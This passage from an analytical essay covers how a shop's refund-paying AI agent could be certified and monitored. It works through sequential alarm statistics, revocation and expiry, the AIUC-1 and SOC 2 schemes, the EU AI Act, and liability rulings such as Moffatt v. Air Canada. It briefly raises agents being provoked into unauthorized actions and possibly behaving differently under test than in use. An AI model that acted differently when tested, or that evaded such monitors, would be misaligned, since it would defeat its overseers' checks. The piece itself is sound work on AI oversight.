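If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 / 0.99) = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and goes home on reaching $100. A fair game gives nobody an average profit, so the gambler can reach $100 at most one time in a hundred. Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies to the safety monitoring of control systems, is the general version:

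P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Because the inequality covers the score's whole history, the firm can check the score after every case and stop whenever it likes. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1% however long the monitoring lasts. If the true rate is below 1%, the game is unfavorable and a false alarm is even less likely.

The cases don't have to be independent, but the chance of failure on each one, given everything that came before, must be at most 1%. An agent that fails on 3% of weekend requests and almost never on weekdays could set off the alarm even though its monthly average is below 1%.

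### How long the alarm takes

Suppose the failure rate is 5% from the day monitoring starts. The logarithm of the score then rises by an average of

D = 0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per graded case. It has to reach ln 100, or about 4.61, which takes about 4.61 / 0.0413 ≈ 112 cases on average. The true average is a dozen or so higher, because the last failure usually carries the score past 100.

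At 1,000 graded cases a month, 112 cases take a little over three days. In that time the agent handles about 11,200 requests and pays about 560 forbidden refunds, worth up to $112,000.

A better statistical method would hardly shorten the wait. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that even if the rates before and after a change were known in advance, the shortest possible delay would grow in proportion to the same kind of ratio (the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by D). To shorten the wait, the firm has to grade more cases or accept more false alarms.

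The simple score also has a serious flaw because it falls while the agent is doing well. After 1,000 graded cases with ten failures, it stands at about 2 in 100 billion. If the failure rate then jumped to 5%, the score would need about 710 more graded cases to reach 100. That would take three weeks, during which the agent would pay about 3,550 forbidden refunds.

The usual fix, known as CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The delay is then at most about 112 cases again, however long the good period lasted. But each reset gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, and eventually it will. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends this kind of monitoring to many other types of data and bounds how often false alarms occur. Setting the alarm at 100 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 100 graded cases apart on average, although the real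 gap would usually be much longer. To guarantee an average of at least a year, or 12,000 graded cases, the firm can set the alarm at 12,000. Detecting a jump to 5% then takes about 227 graded cases, by which time the agent has paid roughly 1,140 forbidden refunds.

### Choosing the rates and the number of cases

A monitor built to detect 5% can miss a smaller rise completely, because with these multipliers the score tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 2.5%. An agent that failed on 2% of requests would break its certificate every month, probably without setting off the original alarm. Singh shows that a monitor with a single alternative can let such an excess accumulate indefinitely, while one that combines many alternatives keeps it bounded. The firm could run three scores, with alternatives of 2%, 5% and 10%, and monitor their average. The average of several fair games is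 also a fair game, so Ville's inequality still applies. When the true rate is 5%, detection would take at most about 27 extra cases.

Small rises also take much longer to detect. The table uses the simple score with the alarm at 100, and sets the alternative equal to the true rate.

| True failure rate | Graded cases before the alarm | Requests handled | Forbidden refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
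| 2% | 1,180 | 118,000 | 2,350 |
| 5% | 112 | 11,200 | 560 |
| 10% | 32 | 3,200 | 320 |

A rise to 2% therefore costs the shop about seven times as many refunds before the alarm as a rise to 10%.

The reference rate depends on what the alarm is for. An alarm meant to void the certificate should use the certified rate, because an agent that goes from 0.1% to 0.8% has become eight times worse without making the certificate false. The shop would still want to know about that change, so it could run a second monitor with a lower reference rate as an early warning, or use a detector that needs no reference rate. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) constructs such detectors for cases where the behavior before and after the change is unknown.

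Grading 1,000 cases at five minutes each takes about 83 hours a month. Grading 10,000 would cut the 560 forbidden refunds to 56 but take 833 hours. The firm can do better by grading only requests that the agent paid, since the others can't be failures. If the agent pays half of all requests, rates of 1% and 5% overall become 2% and 10% of paid requests, and the alarm takes about 55 graded cases instead of 112. The firm then also has to track the share of requests that the agent pays, because if that share doubled, forbidden refunds would double even if the rate among paid requests stayed the same.

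### Late and missing outcomes

All these delays assume that the firm grades each case immediately. If the warehouse takes two weeks to inspect a returned jacket, the alarm comes two weeks later. At a 5% failure rate, the agent pays about 2,300 more forbidden refunds in that time.

Missing outcomes weaken the claim more because they may not be missing at random. A shop that grades only the requests customers complain about will tend to miss wrongful payments, since customers have little reason to complain about receiving money they weren't owed. Singh warns that conclusions from the cases with a clear outcome may not hold for the others if whatever raises the failure rate also affects which outcomes are clear. A fraudster who sends blurred receipts could both raise the failure rate and make outcomes unclear. Counting every unclear case as a failure is safe, but if more than about 2.5% of cases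 are unclear, they will eventually set off the alarm on their own.

Grading errors also slow the alarm. If the grader misses a fifth of forbidden refunds, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the alarm takes about 186 cases to go off.

Monitoring can use signals that arrive sooner than outcomes. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a running likelihood ratio to scores from a verifier, a model that estimates after each step whether the agent's work is correct. The method has to learn from labeled examples how those scores are distributed in good and bad runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that learning the distributions weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds with high probability over the calibration sample. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms that learn only from healthy runs and react to surprising behavior, so it needs no examples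 of failure. Such an alarm could warn the shop within minutes that the refund agent is acting strangely. It can't support a claim about forbidden refunds, because it can go off when the agent hasn't broken the policy and can miss a violation in a run that looks ordinary.

### What an alarm should do

Rabanser and colleagues list four possible responses to an alarm: a warning, a pause, a rollback to an earlier version and a shutdown. They note that false alarms erode users' trust, while missed ones let harmful actions proceed. If the shop stops its agent, employees must handle about 3,300 requests a day, roughly 280 hours of work at five minutes each. Leaving an agent with a 5% failure rate running costs up to $33,000 a day.

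Using two thresholds, 20 and 100, would help. With the simple score, an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, and at a failure rate of 5% it comes after about 73 graded cases. The firm could then notify the shop and grade ten times as many requests. Ville's inequality still applies when the firm uses past results to decide how many cases to grade next, as long as it picks them at random. The remaining 39 or so graded cases would span about 390 requests instead of 3,900, so the agent would pay about 385 forbidden refunds before the score reaches 100, down from 560. At 100, the payment server would send every request to an employee. A rollback is a good alternative if an edit caused the problem, but it does nothing about a new attack.

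Responding to the alarm doesn't recover the money paid out before it. The shop can budget for a few hundred wrong refunds, but it can't take back a customer database that the agent has sent to a stranger. Even one failure of that kind is unacceptable, so the shop needs a gate to block such actions before they happen, as well as a monitor. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends using both.

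### Revocation lists that browsers ignored

Once the firm decides to withdraw the certificate, notice has to reach the payment server. The web has dealt with this problem for years. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the site. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate by adding it to a public list or by reporting it as revoked when a browser checks its status.

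This works only if browsers check the answer and act on it. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post about Google's browser, explains why they mostly didn't. Browsers can't always reach the issuer, for example when a hotel network blocks other sites until the guest logs in, so they accepted the certificate whenever the check failed, a policy called soft-fail. An attacker who can intercept a connection can often block the check too, which is why the post compares soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The checks were also slow, averaging nearly a second. Chrome's developers planned to drop them and instead send browsers a list of important revocations with their regular updates.

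Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, measured how well the system worked. Issuers had revoked more than 8% of the certificates in their data, and websites were still using some of these. The researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that no mobile browser ever checked. Chrome's list contained 0.35% of all revocations. Browsers have since come to rely more on such lists, according to *How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?*

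The refund agent's situation is easier because one payment server has to check one certificate. The server can reasonably hard-fail, meaning it refuses to pay automatically unless it has recent confirmation that the certificate is still valid. If the firm's status service went down for an hour, about 140 requests would wait for an employee.

### Short lifetimes

The web's other answer is to let certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted without opposition to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the world at one moment and becomes less reliable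 with age, and that revocation services are unreliable, while software reliably enforces expiry dates. Let's Encrypt already offers an optional lifetime of six days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

The ballot also limits how long an issuer may rely on an old check of who controls a domain, eventually to 10 days. A behavioral certificate needs a similar limit, since signing last year's test again every month would produce a new date without new evidence. But a computer can check control of a domain in seconds, while grading 300 refund requests takes about 25 hours.

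*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), a paper on certifying that agents use terms in the same way, bases the frequency of retesting on how fast the models and their context change. A one-month lifetime seems sensible for the certificate of a refund agent that the shop updates about once a month, and any change to the manifest should end the certificate earlier. The monthly monitoring sample can supply the evidence for renewal. If its 1,000 graded cases contain no more than four failures, the upper confidence bound is at most about 0.91%, and the firm can sign the 1% claim again without a separate test, provided the agent's files haven't changed.

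A shop that edits the prompt every week would void a monthly certificate within days. It could pay for 25 hours of grading per edit, but it would probably do better to combine its edits into one monthly release and test that before customers use it.

The confirmation that the payment server checks can be much shorter-lived, because issuing it requires no new test. If each confirmation lasts one day, an attacker who blocks news of a revocation gains at most a day. At a 5% failure rate, that limits the extra damage to about 170 forbidden refunds.

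### The monitoring duty in European law

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets no failure rate, sample size or alarm threshold. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

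Article 72's monitoring duty has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also treats the duty as in force since then for AI in certain regulated products. The duty has little practical effect yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers must monitor. These now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

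A system already on the market when those rules start to apply generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Lawyers will have to decide which changes are significant, because a hash shows only that something has changed. A provider that updates its agent often could lose the exemption early.

These rules probably don't cover the shop's refund agent. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions sensitive uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not shop refunds. Unless another law applies, the shop and the testing firm would have to write the monitoring duty into their contract.

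## Writing the certificate, and reading those now on offer

The testing firm can now write the refund agent's certificate. The example below assumes that the shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, so the firm could hash every file. It also assumes that the firm ran the agent ten times on each of 300 requests and saw no forbidden refunds.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | The shop's refund agent as of December 1, 2026: weights, prompts, refund policy, tool code, starting memory, sampling settings and guardrails. Manifest hash 7c1e…a94b. |
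| Claim | With 95% confidence, the agent pays a forbidden refund on at most 1% of requests in the population below. |
| Population | The 100,000 refund requests that the shop received in November 2026, in all languages and product categories. |
| Failure | The payment record shows a refund that the policy in the manifest forbids. An attached guide settles unclear terms such as "lightly used". Wrongly declined refunds and rude replies do not count. |
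| Test design | The firm signed its plan on November 27, before any runs. It drew 300 requests at random and ran the agent ten times on each, with a dummy payment account, a program playing the customer, and the same starting memory every time. Two people judged what the policy allowed on each request without seeing the agent's output. The firm tested one version of the agent. |
| Result | No failures on any of the 300 requests, and no ungraded runs. The policy forbade a refund on 31 of the requests. Over 3,000 runs, the agent paid 1,490 times, declined 610 times and passed the case to an employee 900 times. |
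| Bound | 0.99%, one-sided, counting each request once. |
| Assumptions | Later requests resemble November's. The agent behaves in tests as it does in use. The judges made no mistakes. The simulated customers answered as real ones would. |
| Exclusions | No claim about honesty, about other shops, about organized attacks, or about any subgroup of requests. Only 24 of the sampled requests were in Spanish. |
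| Enforced limits | The payment server rejects any refund that is above $200, goes anywhere but the original payment method, or comes more than 30 days after the delivery date on record. Hash of the rules 52bd…0e1f. The firm found no other way for the agent to move money. |
| Monitoring | The firm grades 1,000 randomly chosen requests a month and keeps a running score that compares a 5% failure rate with 1%. At a score of 20 it warns the shop. At 100 the payment server sends every request to an employee. |
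| Expiry | January 4, 2027, or any change to the manifest or the payment rules, whichever comes first. |
| Revocation | The firm's status service, at the address in the signed file. The payment server checks it daily and stops automatic payments if it gets no valid confirmation. |
| Evidence | Test records and the judges' guide, which the shop may show to another assessor. |
| Issuer and payment | The testing firm signed on December 4, 2026. The shop paid a fixed fee, due whatever the result. The firm did not help to build or repair the agent, owns no part of the vendor, and sells no insurance on the agent. |

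The result field gives the number of forbidden requests, 31, because the agent can fail only on requests that the policy forbids. Thirty-one clean requests support an upper bound of 9.2% on the failure rate within that group. If forbidden requests rose from about 10% of the total to 30% after Christmas, an agent that had passed this test could be paying forbidden refunds on about 2.8% of all requests. The 24 clean requests in Spanish support a bound of 11.7% for Spanish speakers. Neither figure contradicts the 1% claim, which covers November's mix of requests. A shop that expects a different mix needs the counts to work out a bound for its own requests.

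If the shop rented a closed model, the subject field would have to state that nobody had hashed the weights.

### The same test as an advertisement

A vendor could describe this test on its website as "certified safe, 99.9% reliable". The figure comes from wrongly counting all 3,000 runs as independent, which gives a bound of 0.10%. "Certified", "safe" and "reliable" are also wrong, but less obviously.

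| Phrase | Correction |
|---|---|
| "Certified" | A named firm tested one configuration of the agent, and its certificate expires on January 4. |
| "safe" | The agent paid no forbidden refunds on 300 of one shop's requests, and the payment server blocks refunds above $200. |
| "99.9%" | At least 99%, with 95% confidence, on requests like November's. |
| "reliable" | The firm counted forbidden refunds only. The agent may have wrongly declined some customers, and it left 30% of runs to an employee. |

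The vendor could instead write, "In December 2026 an outside firm tested this agent on 300 of one shop's refund requests and found no forbidden refunds, which supports a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence." This is longer but would still fit on a web page.

### AIUC-1

The nearest thing on the market to the refund agent's certificate is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The startup launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to insure, audit and certify agents (Fortune, 2025). AIUC described the certification process in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited for AIUC-1 assess the agent's controls, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews all the material and issues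 the certificate.

On paper, AIUC calls for much of what the specimen contains. It argues that assessors should examine the complete configured system, including prompts, memory, tools and permissions, because studying the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment has suitable controls. It lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, from a new model version to a new customer population. It also prefers records of an agent's actions to the model's account of its reasoning.

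The response also works through a case much like the refund agent's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund. The evidence would include the settings that authorize its tools (control D003.1 in the standard), limits on the rate or size of transactions (D003.2), records of tool calls (D003.3) and, optionally, human approval (D003.4). A separate test, D004.1, checks whether the agent can be made to take unauthorized actions. The D003 settings could support limit claims, and the D004.1 test could expose gaps in them. But a $50 refund for a jacket that was not "lightly used" would use only approved tools and stay within the permitted amounts. To learn how often the agent pays such refunds, the shop would still need a sample of its own requests.

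A large number of tests doesn't fill this gap on its own. KPMG (2026) announced that its agentic platform aIQ Capture had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations and prompt injection attacks. If 900 random requests from one shop had produced no failures, they would support an upper bound of 0.33% on the agent's failure rate there. Tests chosen to provoke an agent are better at finding faults, but they don't represent any company's ordinary traffic, so nobody can convert the number of tests into a failure rate for that traffic.

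The subject field needs the most attention. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. Announcements can also make it unclear which agent was certified. KPMG names the certified product, but Intercom, which sells customer-service software, writes that "Intercom is now AIUC-1 certified", although AIUC says the standard applies to identified systems, not companies. A shop that buys an agent from a certified company has to check that the certificate covers that agent, with the tools the shop will connect to it.

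An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and its holder must pass technical tests every quarter to keep it, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such testing. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces one of these requirements, under which outside experts must evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months. Quarterly testing is much better than an annual audit alone, but it is infrequent for an agent that pays out money all day. If the refund agent's failure rate jumped to 5% just after a retest and nobody was monitoring it, the shop would pay about 15,000 forbidden refunds before the next retest. A shop that updates its agent every month would also release about three versions between retests.

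Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer should ask whether and when a failure makes the certificate lapse. Certified companies can appear in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Such a registry could serve as the revocation address if someone updates it promptly and the buyer's software checks it.

### Who pays the tester

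AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies they rate, an arrangement that helped push ratings too high before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors seeking AIUC-1 certification also choose their own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

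AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims itself, but according to Mindgard, it reportedly designs and prices the policies and earns commission, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on how large the claims are. Suppose a policy costs $10,000 and AIUC's commission is $2,000, of which it forfeits $500 in a bad year. A $100,000 claim then costs the insurer $100,000 and AIUC $500. AIUC might also lose its insurance partner after a run of bad claims, which would hurt it far more. So the founders have a point, but the incentive is weaker than they suggest, and it does not apply to customers who never buy the insurance.

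Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), published by the first accredited auditor, describes a process that raises another difficulty. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's controls, then works with the company to close them, and then runs the technical tests. Schellman audits the evidence last and says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. Repairing an agent before its test is legitimate if the test uses fresh cases. But AIUC then tests a system it helped to repair, which the refund agent's issuer promises not to do.

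AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that financial institutions should be free to use an equivalent method from someone else. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers can itself produce "correlated false confidence". It also says that certification should not imply that an agent is guaranteed to be safe, or that the institution using it is relieved of responsibility.

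Someone pays for the refund certificate too, and the shop is a better payer than the vendor because it loses money if the certificate is wrong. But if the shop also wants to use the certificate to reassure its bank or get cheaper insurance, it has a reason to hope for a flattering result. The fixed fee removes the firm's incentive to pass this particular agent, but the firm still wants the shop's business next year.

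### What the accountants added

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 is an established type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's general controls, and the AICPA governs it.

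Zeltser had objected that AIUC-1 could be called a standard only on AIUC's own authority, since AIUC accredits the auditors. The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of an older professional body. Buyers can also get evidence about both the vendor's general controls and its agent from one combined offering. For example, if the refund agent's vendor let every employee edit the production prompt, a SOC 2 examination might well reveal it.

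Adding SOC 2 does not by itself produce a failure rate for the shop's requests, and it does not separate the company that tests agents from the company that sells insurance on them. SOC 2 also shares some of AIUC-1's weaknesses, since vendors choose the scope and the auditor for both. Zeltser writes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on proposed new criteria until January 15, 2027.

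### Certificates for organizations

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organization uses to manage its AI. Assessors examine the management system, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* adds that companies use the certificate to support bids and security reviews. Certifiers need accreditation from a separate body, an outside check on assessors that AIUC-1 lacks.

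A vendor with this certificate should have someone responsible for changes to its agents and a process for reviewing them, so the shop is more likely to hear about a new model before it arrives. But the vendor could follow every process and still sell a refund agent that fails on 5% of requests. The certificate would leave the specimen's population, result and bound fields empty. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls ISO/IEC 42001 the closest existing scheme to certifiability, but notes that it includes no claim about any particular agent's behavior.

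The same report can contain both kinds of evidence. BSI, which certifies organizations under ISO/IEC 42001, also audits the operational controls for AIUC-1 by examining governance, policies and processes. A buyer should therefore ask which parts of an AIUC-1 report come from running the agent and which from reading documents. Zeltser recommends particular care with the standard's safety and society sections, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

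The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including employment and access to essential services, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, especially if the provider has not applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval procedure.

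The assessment covers matters such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has published references to harmonized European standards, a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The postponed requirements begin to apply in December 2027 and will probably never cover a shop's refund agent. Providers must declare accuracy levels in their instructions for use, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is slightly too harsh in objecting that the Act leaves a deployed agent's operational reliability unmeasured. But the Act sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of test cases, so a declaration of conformity cannot replace the specimen's result and bound.

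### A proposal from finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, comes much closer to the specimen. Its authors work at MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, at the software company Zendesk and at several universities. They propose a standard document for each deployed agent that states how independently the agent works, where it may work, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. The refund agent would fall into the second-highest of five autonomy tiers, which covers agents that handle a whole task but ask a person for help when uncertain. Its permitted actions would include moving funds, which the draft classes as irreversible.

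The draft keeps measures such as task success, consistency and rule compliance separate, because a combined score could hide a critical failure. Testers set minimum results, called floors, before the runs. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no Profile, however good its average. For an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime, one floor requires that it fabricate no facts in the reports it writes. Both of the draft's worked examples expire after a month or on any material change.

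Two of its ideas would improve the specimen. Each entry in a Profile records whether its source is a measurement, the system's configuration, a signed document or someone's statement. If the shop's documents described the agent's database access as read-only but the agent's password also allowed changes, the Profile would record the conflict. The draft also includes a test of the people who supervise an agent, who are occasionally given harmless but wrong proposals to see whether they notice. The refund agent passed 30% of runs to an employee, and the specimen has no evidence of how well employees decide those cases.

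Profiles come in three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running anything. At Level 2, it tests its own agent. At Level 3, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. The level can differ between the four parts of the claim, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. An institution therefore cannot advertise an outside test of its payment controls as though it covered the whole claim. The draft leaves rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest for later. Its required entries include the issuer and the assessor's role but not who paid for the assessment.

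The draft is weakest on statistics. It requires repeated runs but leaves the number of runs as an open research question. A floor of no failures means little without the number of cases tested, because an agent that passes 59 randomly chosen cases could still have a failure rate of up to 5%, at 95% confidence. The worked examples also open with the word "reliable" but give no rate. A Profile for the refund agent would also need the specimen's sample size and bound.

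The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, has proposed a different scale for audits of leading AI developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It would be useful to include such a level in the issuer field, to show at a glance how much the assessor had to take on trust. The certificate would still need the bound, because an auditor with complete access might have tested only ten requests. The top levels would also cost far more than could be justified for a refund agent.

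### Questions for a buyer

Most certificates a shop receives will omit some of the specimen's fields, so the shop has to ask for them. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Asking about each of the specimen's other fields can expose similar gaps.

| Field | Question for the vendor or issuer | Answer that should worry the buyer |
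|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which model, prompts, tools and settings did you test, and do mine match them? | A company name, or "our agent" |
| Claim | What exactly are you asserting, and at what confidence? | "It's safe." |
| Population | Where did the test cases come from, and how did you choose them? | "We ran thousands of attacks," with nothing about ordinary requests |
| Failure | What counted as a failure, and who decided? | "The model graded itself." |
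| Test design | Did you fix the plan before the first run, and how many versions did you try? | "We kept improving it until it passed." |
| Result and bound | How many different cases did you use, how many failed, and what is the upper bound? | A percentage without a count |
| Assumptions | What did you take on trust? | "Nothing." |
| Exclusions | Which of my requests does the claim not cover? | "It works for everyone." |
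| Enforced limits | What stops a bad payment if the model ignores its instructions? | "We told it not to." |
| Monitoring | Who grades real cases between tests, and what did the latest check find? | Last year's report |
| Expiry and revocation | Which changes end the certificate, and how will my payment server find out? | "We'd send you an email." |
| Evidence | May another assessor see the test records? | "They're confidential." |
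| Issuer and payment | Who paid you, what else do you sell them, and what do you lose if you're wrong? | "The vendor pays us when it passes." |

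## Who is liable when a certified agent deviates

The testing firm's certificate would still be true if the refund agent failed 1% of the time, even though the shop would then pay 1,000 forbidden refunds a month and lose up to $200,000. Whether the shop can recover any of this loss from the vendor, the testing firm or an insurer depends on what kind of deviation caused it.

### Four kinds of deviation

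Suppose the agent wrongly refunds $140 for a ruined jacket, but its overall failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the certified bound. The shop has lost money, but the firm made no promise about any individual refund.

A rate above the bound makes the certified claim false, but it doesn't show that anyone was careless. Even a properly calculated bound is sometimes too low, so a firm that certifies many agents may eventually sign a false claim. The shop would also have to prove the higher rate. If the firm's monthly sample of 1,000 graded requests contained 16 forbidden refunds, a statistician could reject a rate of 1% at the usual 5% level, but 12 would not be enough. Civil courts in common-law countries, however, generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. After 12 forbidden refunds, someone who had initially considered every rate equally likely would put the chance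 that the rate exceeds 1% at about 79%. A court could therefore find that the agent had exceeded its certified rate even if the evidence hadn't triggered the firm's alarm. A high rate in January still wouldn't prove that the claim had been false for November's requests.

The third kind is a false statement by the issuer. The firm might write that it drew the 300 requests at random when the vendor had picked them, or sign a bound of 0.10% after counting 3,000 repeated runs as independent. The agent may still be working perfectly.

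The fourth is use outside the certified conditions. If the shop rewrites the prompt on December 10 and keeps the agent running, the certificate still describes the old agent correctly, but it does not cover the one now paying customers.

### The shop and its customers

A customer harmed by the agent will probably complain to the shop first. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a similar complaint in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis. But the reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

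Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

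The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Test results could matter in deciding whether a company was careless. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, whereas a shop with a certificate could at least show that it had paid for a proper test. But the refund certificate would be weak evidence in a case like Moffatt's, because it counts only forbidden payments as failures, and an agent could misstate the policy to customers every day without making one.

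*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, and other courts need not follow it. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. But a higher-profile ruling has since reached the same result. On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made the connection. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*.

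Both rulings concern what an agent said, but when the refund agent wrongly pays out money, the shop is usually the one that loses. Many legal systems let someone reclaim money paid by mistake, with exceptions such as when the recipient has changed position in good faith. A customer could argue for keeping a refund that the shop's own agent approved in writing, and few shops would sue over $140 anyway. The shop should therefore treat failures within the bound as a cost of using the agent, and compare that cost with the wages it saves.

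### European product liability

The vendor may be liable even if it was not careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), includes software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's agent and presents itself as the maker also counts as a manufacturer.

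The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May from December 9. If the refund agent was already on the European market or in service when the firm signed its certificate on December 4, it would fall under the old rules from 1985, which did not mention software. A later update could bring it under the new rules, because under the preamble a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market when it is modified. The preamble lists software updates and an AI system's continuous learning as possible causes of such a modification.

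The shop still couldn't use the directive to recover money lost to forbidden refunds. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. The preamble excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any such damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap and reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their banking credentials.

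The directive could matter if the agent caused physical harm. Suppose a customer wants to return a phone with a swollen battery, and the agent refuses the return and says the phone is safe to charge. The battery catches fire and damages the kitchen. The customer could claim against the phone's manufacturer and perhaps against the agent's vendor. The vendor would probably point out that the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The customer would answer that the defect lay in the software that gave the advice. The customer seems to have the better argument, but a court would have to decide whether the bad advice was a defect in the software or only information.

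### What a certificate does to proof

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The public's expectations set this standard, so a vendor cannot lower it by publishing a failure rate. According to the preamble, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that results. A vendor with a certificate for "dangerous advice on at most 1 in 1,000 requests" would therefore still be liable for the answer that caused the fire.

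The certificate might even help the customer, because the court has to consider how the vendor presented the product. Advertising the agent as "certified safe" could lead the public to expect more than a plain statement of the test result would.

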